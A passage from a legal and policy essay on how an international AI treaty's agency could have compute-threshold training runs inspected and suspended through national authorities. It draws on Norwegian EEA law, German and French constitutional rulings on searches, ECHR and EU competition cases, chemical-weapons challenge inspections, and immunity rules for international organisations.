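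The exception in Article 57(3)(d) covers only a state whose institutions cannot act, so it does not let investigators into a state that could act but refuses. The judges did accept that the ICC may take over a case from a state that deliberately evades its duties, because treaties bind their parties and the statute lists the circumstances "exhaustively and objectively". But taking over a case moves the trial to The Hague without letting foreign investigators enter French buildings. The decision would therefore not support an AI treaty that let inspectors enter without French authorities whenever France stalled.

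### Norway's chain of decisions

Norway has a working example of a chain that runs from an international body to a domestic company. The country is outside the EU but belongs to its single market through the European Economic Area (EEA) Agreement, and in 2018 its parliament, the Storting, accepted an EU package of energy rules. Within the EU, the package lets an agency called ACER decide when national regulators cannot agree on how to run the power cables between their countries. For Norway the process works differently:

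1. ACER prepares a draft, once the regulators have failed to agree for six months or have jointly asked for a decision.
2. The EFTA Surveillance Authority (ESA), which supervises the EEA rules in Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein, adopts the draft with little or no change and addresses it to Norway's energy regulator.
3. The regulator issues its own decision to Statnett, the state company that operates the grid.

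Statnett can appeal to an independent board and then go to the Norwegian courts. If the regulator refuses to act, ESA can sue before the EFTA Court, whose judgment would bind Norway only under international law.

The campaign group Nei til EU ("No to the EU") argued that the Storting should have approved this with a three-quarters majority. In the Supreme Court of Norway's *HR-2023-2030-P* (2023), all 17 judges rejected the claim. On their own, ESA's decisions on cables would fall under the Article 115 exemption for purely international obligations, since they bind only the regulator. But EEA law also requires the regulator to be independent, so ministers cannot instruct it and it is partly outside the government's control. The court agreed with both parties that this amounted to a transfer, though one "at the extreme of what can be considered a transfer of powers".

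This creates a dilemma for an AI treaty. If ministers can instruct the national authority, the agency gains no power in Norway, but a minister who wants to protect a national AI company can block every request. Barring ministers from giving instructions makes the authority more reliable, but the treaty then transfers a small amount of power to the agency. The second option seems better because Norwegian law treats small transfers leniently.

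The lenient category covers "not very intrusive" transfers, which the judges in 2023 called "of limited significance". The 2021 opinion concerned a railway package that let the European Railway Agency take decisions about train operators and manufacturers that Norwegian regulators had taken before. Nei til EU objected, in *Railway package could derail the EEA Agreement*, that separate EFTA bodies are supposed to ensure that EU decisions never take direct effect in Norway. Norway does not belong to the EU, but the Supreme Court of Norway (2021) still advised unanimously that an ordinary majority was enough because the transfer was not radical.

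A narrow power can pass constitutional review in Norway even when it binds companies directly. In 2023, the Supreme Court of Norway again applied the criteria in the railway opinion: the kind of power, how limited its field is, whether Norway takes part on equal terms, whether Norwegian authorities can correct bad effects, and how important the affected social and political interests are. The judges also consider how much discretion the outside body has. The courts give weight to Parliament's view and will overrule it only if the breach of the constitution is beyond reasonable doubt.

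An AI agency would do well on some of these. A suspension power tied to a computation threshold leaves little discretion and concerns a handful of companies, and Norway would have a vote in the agency, which it lacks in ACER. The agency would do worse on the importance of the interests at stake. In the energy case, the judges stressed that ESA could not make major choices for society, such as setting electricity prices or deciding whether to build a cable. Stopping the country's largest AI project looks more like one of those choices than like allocating cable capacity, so a cautious government would still seek the 127 votes.

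The 2023 judgment also settled that the Storting has no duty to count earlier transfers in the same field when it judges how significant a new one is. An agency could in principle start with very little power and gain more in small steps, each approved by an ordinary majority. The judges left open whether particular cases might call for an exception. A series of steps obviously planned to avoid the three-quarters vote would be a good candidate.

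The energy model is least encouraging on speed. ESA has used its power once, on 24 April 2023, to group Norway's foreign cables into regions for calculating capacity. The regulator issued its decision to Statnett on 18 August, 116 days later. Nobody was in a hurry, so the delay doesn't show how fast the two bodies could act. But a developer with 11,700 H100 chips needs 100 days to reach the sample treaty's threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, and a national authority working at this pace would issue its order after the model was finished.

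### Certifying states instead of companies

A much lighter design involves no requests about individual sites. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify whole countries. It would check whether a country has adopted the international standards and whether its regulator can enforce them. Only the regulator would license and inspect companies.

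The model comes largely from aviation. The International Civil Aviation Organization audits how well each state oversees its airlines and publishes the results, but it does not ground aircraft. National regulators handle enforcement. The American regulator, for example, can ban a country's airlines from flying to the United States if that country's oversight falls short. In the AI version, certified states would refuse imports of products that rely on AI from uncertified states, and could stop exporting advanced chips to those states. Trager and colleagues add that a state might have to write these trade rules into its own law to obtain its certificate. Punishing a violator usually takes political effort, which governments prefer to leave to one another. If the trade rules are already law everywhere, a government has to make that effort only if it wants to spare the violator.

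The standards could require national licences for models trained with more than about 10²⁴ FLOP, for the firms that train them, and for data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. A licensed data centre would have to account for every chip it bought, refuse computing time to unlicensed firms, and report customers who were training frontier models.

Acting through national authorities raises almost no constitutional difficulty. Trager and colleagues point out that the arrangement does not need a treaty to grant specific powers, since each state acts under its own trade and safety laws. It also keeps technical secrets within each country. Governments with leading companies know that an international inspector who examines the best developers might carry their methods to a competitor.

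The weakness of certification is that an audit can establish that Germany has a competent regulator with good laws, but not that nobody in Germany is running a secret cluster. The paper itself cites a remark by Hans Blix, a former head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, that passengers would trust the inspection notice in a lift less if it said the building's owner had done the inspection. Withdrawing a certificate is also a slow response to one suspicious site, and it affects every exporter in the country. Certification is better suited to checking whether national authorities are fit for their job than to replacing the agency's requests to them.

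### One request on its way to a data centre

An article that combines these lessons might follow the list of powers in the sample treaty:

> **Article 7.** (1) The agency shall address its requests and decisions only to the national authority of a state party. They bind that state and no company or person.
>
> (2) The national authority shall carry out each request under national law within the time that Annex D allows. No minister may instruct it on an individual request.
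>
> (3) Agency inspectors may attend every measure at a site. They have no power to compel anyone and shall act only when an official of the national authority is present.
>
> (4) If a state party misses a deadline, the other parties shall presume that it has failed to cooperate, unless it shows that a court refused permission or that events beyond its control prevented it from complying.

Suppose a registered data centre in northern Norway has 11,700 H100 chips, and its operator has declared only small jobs for many customers. The electricity records it files under Annex A show a steady, nearly full load for 40 days, which looks much more like one large training run.

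The agency sends the duty officer at the Norwegian authority a request that names the site, the Article 6 power it relies on, the reasons for suspicion and the evidence it wants secured. The officer checks that the request falls within the listed powers and that Norwegian law allows the measures. He does not decide whether the suspicion is convincing, just as Norway's energy regulator may not reopen the merits of an ESA decision. If the visit needs a judge's permission, he applies for it.

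Within 48 hours of the request, Norwegian officials arrive with two agency inspectors. The officials hand the operator an order under Norwegian law to preserve its logs and model files. They have the legal power to open the server room and demand passwords. The inspectors tell the officials where to look, watch what they do and take away copies the officials made.

Three days of analysis confirm that a training run will pass 10²⁶ FLOP. The agency requires Norway to suspend the run, and a day later the Norwegian authority orders the operator to stop it. The order comes on day 46 of the 100 the run needs, so the developer has a little under half the computation it wanted.

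An agency that could bind the company directly might save a day or two at the start and another at the end. The time lost is small for a run of this length. But the limit in Scher and colleagues' draft is much lower, and a 1,600-chip cluster would need only a week to reach it, so the same six days would use up most of that time.

### Where the chain can break

The six-day figure depends on everyone in Norway doing what the treaty requires. A warning to the operator would do more harm than a slow official, because the run takes months but a technician can delete logs and move model files in an hour. The risk of a leak grows with the number of people who know about the visit. If each has an independent one per cent chance of leaking, the risk is about 6 per cent with six people and about 26 per cent with thirty. The one per cent is invented, but the increase is a good reason not to tell ministries,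 local police or the energy company until the team is at the gate. The authority could also put a team on standby before the agency discloses the address. A parliament would have to make it an offence to warn the operator. The agency should keep watching the electricity meter, because a sudden fall in load between the request and the visit would be evidence of a leak.

A weak authority may fail simply because it lacks staff. A small state may have four people who understand AI training, and none on duty at weekends. Trager and colleagues suggest that the international body could monitor firms for any state that asks, while the state itself imposes the penalties. Monitoring at a state's request is much easier to defend than inspection imposed by an outside body, and it gives the state better specialists than it could afford itself. In France, a French official would still have to accompany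 the agency's staff, so borrowing experts would make up for a lack of expertise but not for a shortage of officials.

Capture is harder to detect. An authority's staff may hope to work for the companies they supervise, or may have absorbed the government's view that data centres bring jobs and foreign inspectors cause trouble. The ban on ministers' instructions in Article 7(2) protects the authority from the government but not from the industry. The agency can test for capture by occasionally requesting reports on sites it already knows well and comparing them with its own information. Published audits of the authority, as in aviation, would add some pressure. Neither measure will catch an authority that behaves properly until an important case arises.

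An unwilling state is the worst case. Its government may be sponsoring the secret training run, or may have decided that its leading company is too valuable to stop. It can then use every legitimate objection in the treaty to cause delay. A national security exception helped the ICC statute through French review, but if an AI treaty copied it, such a government could invoke it in almost every case, since almost any frontier model has some military use. A better clause would let the state refuse a particular method, such as copying the model files, only if it offers another way to establish the same facts. Even so, no design that relies on national authorities can get inspectors into a site if the state is determined to keep them out. An agency with direct powers would have the same difficulty, because it has no police either. Direct powers help much more against slow or captured officials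 than against a hostile government.

### Deadlines, inspectors and a presumption

Fixed deadlines are the simplest remedy. A duty to act within 48 hours is an ordinary obligation between states, so it transfers no powers, and it obliges each parliament to pass the laws and pay for the night shifts needed to meet it. But unless missing the deadline has a consequence, the other parties learn only when the breach occurred.

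Norway has accepted one such consequence. Under the same energy package, the state must supply certain information within a set time. If it fails to, ESA may ask the company directly, then order it to answer, and finally fine it up to one per cent of its annual turnover. The Supreme Court of Norway regarded this as a real transfer of powers, and the power to fine as significant. The court still placed it in the lenient category, because ESA could ask for information only for one narrow purpose, very few companies were likely to receive a request, and the Norwegian authorities could always prevent one by supplying the information on time. ESA had never used the power.

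An AI treaty could copy this direct request for documents such as chip inventories and training logs, giving the agency a way round a slow authority. The French position is less certain. The Constitutional Council objected to the Prosecutor acting alone even without force, but only "in the absence of special circumstances", which it did not explain. A state's failure to meet a treaty deadline might qualify, but that is too uncertain to rely on for ratification, so the direct request is better as an optional protocol for states whose constitutions allow it. A penalty of one per cent of turnover is also a weak deterrent for a company that expects large profits from its model.

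Agency inspectors attend every visit to guard against a different problem. The national authority may look in the wrong place or report less than it found. Article 99(1) of the ICC statute similarly lets the court ask that named people attend and assist while national officials carry out a request. The Constitutional Council reviewed the whole statute and raised no objection to this provision. The legal risk is therefore low as long as the inspectors stay with the national officials escorting them.

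The practical burden is greater, especially if inspectors live permanently at the largest sites. Filling one post day and night takes 168 hours a week, or nearly five people working 35 hours each. A state with ten such sites would need about 48 officials just to accompany the inspectors. It could avoid needing most of them by basing the inspectors in a nearby office, keeping a small joint team on call, and using cameras and meters to monitor the sites at night. The team would then respond perhaps an hour or two more slowly. Resident inspectors also learn more about the developers' methods than occasional visitors do, so the states with the most to lose will resist them.

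Article 7(4) creates a presumption against a state that stalls. The state then has to explain itself, and the other parties do not have to prove that something illegal happened at a site they have not been allowed to see. They may respond in the meantime, for example by suspending chip exports. The presumption applies only between states and has no direct effect on companies. It also resembles what the French judges accepted when they let the ICC take cases from states that evade their duties, provided that the treaty defines the trigger objectively. A missed deadline would meet that condition, but "insufficient cooperation" as judged by the agency would not.

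A missed deadline should create a presumption only that the state has breached its duty to cooperate. If it also proved that the state had allowed a dangerous model, in breach of Article 2, the agency could establish that breach by sending a small authority more requests than it can handle. Annex D should therefore cap the number of urgent requests that a state must handle at once. Rival governments might still press the agency to send a competitor the maximum number.

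How well the presumption deters violations depends on what the other parties can and will do in response. A halt in chip deliveries would hurt Norway within months. It would also hurt the United States, whose companies have most of their advanced chips made in Taiwan. But those companies design the chips that most other countries buy, so the United States could retaliate in kind, and its allies would hesitate to impose a halt. Trade rules that take effect automatically, as Trager and colleagues propose, would make allies less hesitant but would not reduce the United States' greater power to retaliate. A government that expects a decisive advantage from the model may also finish the run despite being identified as a violator and penalized.

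A state that wants to stall will also try to use the exceptions in paragraph 4. A claim that events were beyond its control is easy enough to check. A court's refusal is harder to deal with, because a government could invite one by sending its weakest lawyer to ask for permission, and no treaty that respects judicial independence can treat an honest judge's decision as bad faith.

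## Judicial warrants for inspections

Under the sample Article 7, a state can excuse a missed deadline by showing that a court refused to permit the inspection. The usefulness of an inspection power therefore depends on which visits need a judge's approval and what the judge may ask. Officials can usually visit a registered data centre without a warrant, and some European countries even allow surprise searches of companies, with court review only afterwards. Germany is stricter, so a procedure that German judges accept should satisfy most others.

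### When officials need a judge

Article 13(2) of Germany's Basic Law allows only a judge to authorise a search, or another authority designated by law "when time is of the essence" (English wording from CJAD's *Search and seizure*, part of a database on cooperation with the ICC). The article protects the home, but the Federal Constitutional Court ruled in 1971, in a case about a dry cleaner's, that it also covers business premises. The same ruling exempted many official visits from the warrant requirement, because a search means an attempt to find something that the occupier does not want to reveal. An official who visits during working hours to check that a firm follows the rules is not searching, and needs only a statute that defines the purpose and limits of the visit.

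An agency inspector who counts the chips in a registered hall and compares the total with the company's declaration is probably not conducting a search. If the inspector wants to open a locked room that the operator says is empty, the visit becomes a search, and the accompanying German official needs a warrant from a judge.

The European Convention on Human Rights, which binds 46 states, sets a lower minimum. Article 8 protects the home, and in *Niemietz v Germany* (1992) the European Court of Human Rights extended it to a lawyer's office. German officials had searched the office to identify the writer of an insulting letter to a judge. They had a warrant, but it covered any relevant document without limit, and the court found a violation. In *Société Colas Est and Others v. France* (2002), the court extended Article 8 to companies and ruled in favor of the road builders who had brought the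 case. Inspectors had raided the offices of several road builders at once under a 1945 ordinance that did not require a judge's approval. According to the full judgment, they also took documents about contracts that were not on the investigation's list.

However, the European Court of Human Rights does not require a judge to approve an inspection beforehand. In *Delta Pekárny v Czech Republic* (2014), it found a violation over a raid on a bakery company, but the missing warrant was not in itself the reason, according to *Strasbourg's Long Shadow*, a Wolters Kluwer article on competition inspections. An effective court review afterwards can make up for the lack of a warrant, but the company had not received one. At the time, only 14 EU states required court approval before a competition raid, according to Wolters Kluwer's *No More Dawn Raids in the Czech Republic*.

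The Czech competition office nevertheless stopped its raids after the ruling. In March 2015 it announced that it would resume them without any change in the law, according to Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition on Dawn Raids in the Czech Republic has Ended* (2015). An AI agency could similarly be unable to inspect in a country for several months, so its founders should settle the procedure before the first search.

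The European Court of Human Rights' *BRD* (2025) shows what kind of later review is enough when inspectors have no warrant. Romanian competition inspectors searched a bank's offices in 2008 without one. The bank lost its challenge to the search because Romania's highest court had later examined whether the inspection was necessary and proportionate. The inspectors had also copied only 32 emails and listed every document they looked at, which counted against the bank. But the bank won its complaint about a separate criminal investigation, in which prosecutors had taken two of its computers and no court had properly reviewed the seizure.

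If states make prohibited training runs a crime, many searches for such runs will fall under criminal procedure, where judges tend to be stricter. In *Pl. ÚS 3/09* (2010), the Czech Constitutional Court called criminal searches of non-residential premises an obvious interference with private life and noted with concern that Czech law did not provide for immediate court review of them. The agency should plan for a warrant whenever it suspects a hidden run, even in countries where competition officials inspect without one.

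### What the judge decides and what the agency decides

Under EU competition law, an international inspectorate and local judges have shared this work for decades. In January 1987 the chemical company Hoechst turned away European Commission officials who suspected a plastics cartel. A German court at first refused a warrant because nobody had shown it any facts supporting the suspicion, and the officials did not get in until April. The European Court of Justice set out the rules in its *Hoechst* judgment of 1989 and repeated them a month later in *Dow Benelux NV v Commission of the European Communities* (1989).

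Commission officials may enter a company's offices and ask to see files, but they may not force a door or search without the management's permission. If the company resists, the officials need the help of national authorities, who follow national procedure. The national judge checks that the Commission's decision is authentic and that the force it requests is neither arbitrary nor excessive. The Commission decides whether the inspection is necessary, and only the Court of Justice may overrule that assessment.

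French judges found this hard to reconcile with their own constitution. In 1983 the Constitutional Council had required a judge to verify that each search was justified in the particular circumstances. When French officials applied in 1998 to search the company Roquette Frères, they gave the judge little more than the Commission's decision and a copy of *Hoechst*. The judge approved the search, the company appealed, and France's highest civil and criminal court asked the Court of Justice in Luxembourg whether a judge could refuse approval in such a case.

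The European Court of Justice reached a compromise in *Roquette Frères* (2002). The Commission must explain what it suspects, how the company is involved and what it is looking for, in enough detail to show that it has solid evidence. The judge may not demand the evidence itself, partly because doing so could expose informants. If the explanation isn't detailed enough, the judge must ask for more detail as quickly as possible before refusing a warrant, and the Commission may reply orally. The judge may refuse if the suspected offence is so minor, or the company's part in it so small, that a forced search would be plainly disproportionate. A developer accused of secretly training a dangerous model could rarely use that argument, but a landlord who had rented it the building might.

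An AI treaty could copy these rules, but they are acceptable within the EU largely because the Court of Justice can review inspections. A company that thinks the Commission had no grounds for an inspection can ask the court to annul the decision ordering it, and if the company succeeds, the Commission may not use what it found. EU law also obliges national judges to cooperate with the Commission. Unless the AI treaty provided for an independent tribunal and required national judges to cooperate in a similar way, a judge in Lille would have good reason to return to the 1983 rule and ask for the documents.

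Under the competition cases, inspectors also may not use evidence unrelated to the stated purpose of their visit. However, the European Court of Justice allowed the Commission to open a new investigation based on what it had seen. Under the same rule, agency inspectors looking for a training run who found invoices for unregistered chips could not use the invoices in that case, but could make a new request about the chips.

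### Challenge inspections for chemical weapons

Arms-control negotiators have already had to allow for search warrants. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any party can request a challenge inspection in another, and the inspected state cannot veto it. The convention's Executive Council can stop the inspection only within 12 hours and by a vote of three-quarters of its members. Part X of the Verification Annex, which the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site publishes as *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, sets out the later steps.

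| Latest time, counted from the inspectors' arrival in the country | Step |
|---|---|
| 12 hours before | The state learns which site the inspectors want to see |
| 12 hours after | The state starts recording every vehicle that leaves |
| 24 hours after | At a declared site, inspectors reach the perimeter |
| 36 hours after | At any other site, inspectors reach the perimeter, or a wider one that the state proposes |
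| 108 hours after | Inspectors get access inside |

A state that uses all the time it is allowed can therefore keep inspectors out of an undeclared site for five days after it learns the address. Once inside, the inspectors have up to 84 hours.

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state facing a challenge inspection must allow "the greatest degree of access", but may take account of its constitutional obligations on property rights and on searches and seizures. It may not use those obligations to hide a violation. If it withholds full access, it must make every reasonable effort to resolve the suspicion by other means. The allowance for constitutional obligations and the inspection timetable together give the state time to obtain a warrant. Germany and France both joined the convention without amending their constitutions.

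A five-day delay is tolerable for chemical weapons inspections because chemicals leave traces, and inspectors can take air and soil samples at the perimeter while they wait. A finished computation leaves no such traces, and a week-long run would be mostly done by the time inspectors got in.

The convention's rules on managed access, which let a state protect unrelated secrets, would also need rewriting. A state may cover sensitive equipment, log off its computers and turn off devices that display data. At a chemical plant this protects trade secrets while inspectors sample the pipes, but at a data centre the inspectors need to examine the computers themselves. A more useful model is the rule that lets the state restrict the analysis of a sample to whether it contains a listed chemical. With inspectors watching, data centre staff could run an agreed program that reports only how much computation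 each job has used. The inspectors would have to compare the result with the number of chips and the electricity bill, since an operator could falsify the logs.

The exit rules are even weaker for AI. Inspectors may examine goods vehicles that leave, subject to managed access, but not people or their private cars. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, so a person could carry it out on a drive smaller than a phone.

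Nuclear inspectors can give shorter notice. The Additional Protocol of 1997 gives the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) access beyond declared nuclear material. The IAEA must normally give 24 hours' notice. If its inspectors are already visiting a site, they can ask to see another building there with two hours' notice, or less in exceptional cases. Two hours is realistic because the state has listed the site and the operator expects visits. If the IAEA wants to take samples elsewhere and the state cannot provide access, the state must try to satisfy the inspectors at a neighbouring location or by other means.

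As far as is publicly known, no state has ever requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention, so nobody knows how well the procedure works. The United States accused Iran of violations for years without requesting one. After the chemical attack on Douma in April 2018, an American-led coalition bombed Syrian sites within a week. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the coalition should have requested an inspection instead. *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?* (Wasil, 2024) points out that the convention's inspectors did not officially investigate after the United States accused Russian forces of using chemical weapons in Ukraine in 2024. The convention is good evidence that European states will ratify a clause of this kind. But no European judge has had to decide on a warrant for a challenge inspection,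 and governments may be as reluctant to request inspections over AI as they have been over chemical weapons.

### A Saturday application in Leipzig

Suppose the parties have lowered the sample treaty's threshold to 10²⁴ FLOP. An intelligence service tells the agency that a dealer has delivered 1,600 H100 chips to an unregistered warehouse near Leipzig. The service's source works for the dealer. The agency sends its request to the German authority at 4 p.m. on a Saturday.

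The agency cannot itself apply to a German court for a warrant. If prohibited training is a crime in Germany, a public prosecutor applies to the investigating judge at the local court. If it is only a regulatory offence, the authority applies under its own statute. The tenant is not told about the application in either case.

The authority's duty officer spends three hours collecting evidence that German officials can vouch for. The grid operator's records show that the warehouse has drawn more than two megawatts day and night since Thursday, about what 1,600 such chips and their cooling would need. The commercial register lists the tenant as a furniture dealer. The application, which follows the requirements in *Roquette*, covers:

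- the suspected breach and the tenant's part in it;
- the facts behind the suspicion, with the agency's reasons for trusting them;
- the evidence that the officials want, such as job logs, model files and purchase records;
- the powers they need, including the power to break locks;
- the reasons for believing that a warning would lead the tenant to destroy evidence.

A judge bound by the *Roquette* rules would accept a detailed summary of what an informant reported without learning the informant's name. German law expects judges to form their own view of the suspicion, so a summary from a foreign service might not be enough on its own. The power records make the informant's report much less important, because a furniture store would have difficulty explaining why it uses two megawatts. If the agency has only intelligence, a state could let a security-cleared judge read the original report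 in private. The foreign service would have to agree, and some services would rather lose the case than show a document to a foreign court. Cases that rest on intelligence alone are the most likely to fail, and a French judge who applied the 1983 rule would probably be the hardest to persuade.

The judge also protects companies against misuse of the agency. A government could invent an informant to get inspectors into a competitor's data centre. A judge might detect this by asking the agency why it believes the informant's report.

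If the judge received the application at seven and signed the warrant at half past eight, that would be fast but not extraordinary. In *Roquette*, which did not concern an emergency, the French authorities applied for a warrant on 14 September 1998 and the judge signed it the same day. The inspectors entered on 16 September, six days after the Commission's decision.

The team could reach the warehouse by half past ten on Saturday night, but German criminal procedure allows night searches of homes and business premises only in exceptional cases. The officials therefore watch the building until six on Sunday morning and then enter, 14 hours after the agency's request.

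### What the delay costs

The table compares several delays with the time a hidden cluster needs to finish a run, and gives the share of the run that the cluster completes while officials wait. It assumes, as before, that H100 chips operate at half their theoretical capacity.

| Delay | 16,000 chips, 10²⁴ FLOP (17.5 hours) | 1,600 chips, 10²⁴ FLOP (7.3 days) | 11,700 chips, 10²⁶ FLOP (100 days) |
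|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours (nuclear notice on a site already under inspection) | 11% | 1% | under 0.1% |
| 6.5 hours (Leipzig, with entry at night) | 37% | 4% | 0.3% |
| 14 hours (Leipzig, with entry at dawn) | 80% | 8% | 0.6% |
| 24 hours (normal nuclear notice) | finished | 14% | 1% |
| 5 days (longest wait for a challenge inspection) | finished | 68% | 5% |

If a judge rules quickly, the loss is tolerable at the 1,600-chip site, but even a quick ruling may come too late at the 16,000-chip site.

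Evidence can disappear much faster. An operator can cancel a job in seconds and make encrypted disks unreadable by deleting one key. Sending two terabytes abroad over a ten-gigabit connection takes about 27 minutes. No court can act that quickly. While the operator suspects nothing, the only harm in waiting for a judge is that the computation continues, but if word of the inspection leaks, officials may have less than half an hour to secure the evidence.

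Under German law, officials may search without a judge's approval only if there is imminent danger, or "danger in delay", meaning that waiting for a decision would put the success of the search at risk. An earlier ruling of the Federal Constitutional Court, discussed in *Constitutional Court Reaffirms Privacy of the Home in Search and Seizure Decision*, rejected broad excuses for skipping the judge and required the later review to be more than a formality. The general fact that computers can erase data quickly would therefore not be enough to justify a search without a judge, but a technician's message warning the tenant probably would be.

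The Federal Constitutional Court went further in *Constitutional requirements relating to the establishment of a judicial standby duty* (2019). A prosecutor had ordered the search of a man's home at 4:44 on a Saturday morning, and the file recorded no attempt to reach a judge. The local court had no judge on duty until ten. The Constitutional Court held that a judge must be available from six in the morning until nine in the evening every day of the year, and also at night if night searches are needed more than exceptionally. If the state fails to provide a judge when required, officials may not use the resulting delay to justify searching without a judge's order.

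Challenge inspections would be rare, so the ruling probably does not oblige any German court to keep a judge on call at night for them. Officials could then enter without a warrant at three in the morning only if they had specific evidence of imminent danger, and would otherwise have to wait until six.

### Saving time without bypassing the judge

The sample treaty's Article 6 refers to Article 8 for registered facilities and Article 9 for suspected sites. Those two articles could read:

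> **Article 8.** (1) Agency inspectors may visit a registered facility at any hour, on two hours' notice to the national authority.
>
> (2) Each state party shall make consent to these visits a condition of the operator's licence. The operator shall obtain the same consent from every customer that uses the facility.
>
> **Article 9.** (1) To inspect a suspected site, the agency shall tell the national authority what breach it suspects, what facts support the suspicion, and what evidence it seeks. It need not name its sources.
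>
> (2) Where national law requires a warrant, the national authority shall apply for one without warning the occupier. Each state party shall keep a judge available for such applications at all hours.
>
> (3) If specific facts show that someone is likely to destroy or move evidence before a judge can decide, the national authority may enter at once, pause the computers and secure them. It shall apply to a judge within 24 hours of entry. No one may examine the contents until the judge has approved.

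Consent through the licence is the easiest of these measures. It prevents most disputes over entry to registered sites, but does not cover unregistered ones. Paragraph 2 extends it to customers because many data centres rent space to companies that bring their own machines. An operator who withdraws consent risks losing the licence, but the authority still needs a warrant to enter by force, as the Commission does when a company resists. The refusal would be good evidence for the judge, and it might justify urgent entry if the operator seemed to be stalling.

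German law does not allow judges to sign warrants for all registered sites in advance for the authority to use when needed. A judge has to examine a specific suspicion, and the Federal Constitutional Court decided in 1997 that a search warrant expires after six months at the latest. EU law allows a warrant before the company has refused entry, but only if there is reason to expect resistance or the destruction of evidence. The authority can still prepare the rest of the application before a suspicion arises. If it keeps a file on each large site with floor plans, the owner's details and a draft application, the three hours in Leipzig might shrink to one. This preparation helps most at registered sites, although visits there seldom need a warrant.

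Orders to preserve data protect evidence that the tenant does not control. The Council of Europe's cybercrime convention requires its parties to be able to order a holder of computer data to preserve it for up to 90 days and to keep the order secret. In Germany, such an order does not require a search warrant, because nobody has to enter a building. The authority should send one to the grid company, the internet provider and the chip dealer as soon as the request arrives, if it can trust them. The tenant should receive his order only when the inspectors arrive, because sending it earlier would reveal the investigation.

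Overnight delays are the easiest to shorten. Germany could give one of its more than 600 local courts jurisdiction over all searches under the treaty, with a small rota of judges who understand the subject. Australia's law on chemical weapons inspections, as published by the Australian Government (2014), provides for warrants by telephone. The Bundestag could also relax the rule against night searches for computing sites. The Federal Constitutional Court justifies the special protection at night by people's need for undisturbed rest in their homes, which doesn't apply to a building used only for servers. In the Leipzig case, entry at 10:30 p.m. would cut the delay from 14 hours to 6.5.

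Urgent entry under Article 9(3) matters most after a leak. It should survive review by the European Court of Human Rights, where a prompt and thorough examination by a judge can replace a warrant. German judges would look closely at the "specific facts", so officials need to write down what they knew, when they learned it and whether they tried to reach a judge. The ban on examining the contents limits the intrusion while the judge decides, but officials cannot tell during that time whether the machines were training a prohibited model. That could last up to a day, or longer if the judge takes time.

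Inspectors have to take control of the machines before any discussion with the company. In the Romanian case, the inspectors arrived at 10:15 and started at one o'clock, after the head of the bank's legal department had come, and the European Court of Human Rights counted the wait for a legal representative in their favour. At a data centre, a company could send a two-terabyte model abroad six times in two hours and 45 minutes. Inspectors there can also wait for the lawyer, but only after disconnecting the network and moving the staff away from the keyboards.

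If a false alarm led to a 24-hour pause of 1,600 chips, it would cost an innocent company about $96,000 at an assumed rental price of $2.50 per chip per hour, not counting any losses from customers' missed deadlines. A state's judges will probably be more willing to approve urgent entry if the state compensates companies promptly, whether or not its officials made a mistake. If companies have to sue for the money, they will have a stronger reason to resist entry.

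## Remedies for companies and individuals

If German officials wrongly pause a company's computers, the company can sue Germany. Redress will be much harder to get if the agency itself causes the harm, for example if an inspector's copy of the company's training code reaches a competitor. Treaties usually give international organisations immunity, so national courts must dismiss claims against them unless they consent to being sued.

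Immunity would prevent a court in the home country of a leading AI company from ordering the agency to hand over its inspection files or forbidding it to revisit a site. But European courts increasingly ask what an injured person receives in exchange for losing the right to sue, and some have disregarded immunity when the person receives nothing.

### What must replace a national court

The leading case is the European Court of Human Rights' *Waite and Kennedy v. Germany* (1999). Two British programmers had worked for years at the European Space Agency's operations centre in Darmstadt through a series of outside firms. When their contracts ended in 1990, they argued that German law had made them employees of the space agency. Three levels of German labour courts dismissed the claim because the space agency had immunity. The European Court's judges unanimously found that this did not violate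 the right to a court. They found that the men had two "reasonable alternative means" of protecting their rights. The men could have gone to the space agency's independent appeals board, which could annul staff decisions and award compensation, or sued the firms that had hired them out.

A staff appeals board would not help an AI company, which has no employment relationship with the agency and usually no contract. Under the space agency's rules, a member state can take a claim for other damage to arbitration, so an outsider without a contract depends on its government to act. A company in dispute with its government over an inspection therefore needs a right to complain in its own name.

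The Strasbourg test has an exception. In 2013 the European Court of Human Rights upheld the UN's immunity against relatives of people killed at Srebrenica, although they had no other remedy against it. That case concerned military operations under the Security Council's special powers, and an agency founded by an ordinary treaty should not expect the same treatment. National courts have also been stricter. In 2009 Belgium's highest court upheld a judgment that had set aside the immunity of the Western European Union, a defence organisation, because its internal appeals body was not independent enough.

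Germany reached a similar rule through its disputes over European law. In 1974 the Federal Constitutional Court said that it would test the European Community's acts against German basic rights as long as (*solange*) the Community lacked comparable protection. In 1986 it said it would no longer do so as long as the Community's own court generally provided that protection. In a 1981 case about a Eurocontrol employee, it also accepted that Germany could close its courts to a claim against an international organisation if an adequate tribunal heard the claim instead.

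In a November 2022 order on the European Patent Office, the Federal Constitutional Court said that, for protection to be adequate, people must be able to challenge the organisation's acts before an independent body that reviews both facts and law. That body must hear them, let them choose their own lawyer, and have effective sanctions for violations. One level of review is enough, and the judges do not need the same tenure as German judges.

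The companies that complained about the Patent Office's appeal boards lost because nobody may challenge an international organisation's acts directly before the German court. The earliest complaint took 12 years to decide. But the judges doubted whether the boards had met the minimum standard of legal protection before a reform in 2016. Until then, the head of the boards was also a vice-president of the Patent Office and had to follow its president's instructions. The president also proposed the boards' members for appointment and could propose disciplinary action against them. A new AI agency might easily repeat this mistake by putting a small complaints panel in its Director-General's office.

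The tribunal must also remain sound after ratification. Under the 2022 order, the German government and parliament must keep monitoring an organisation that exercises transferred powers, and must seek a treaty amendment if the legal protection it provides falls below the minimum. A structural fault, but not an isolated mistake, can make the law approving the treaty unconstitutional years later.

Article 7 of the sample treaty seems to avoid much of this, because a company receives its orders from a national authority that it can sue at home. However, the authority does not decide whether the agency's suspicion is convincing. If the national court reviews only the authority's conduct, nobody answers the company's main objection. If the court also reviews and rejects the agency's finding, the state may have to break the treaty.

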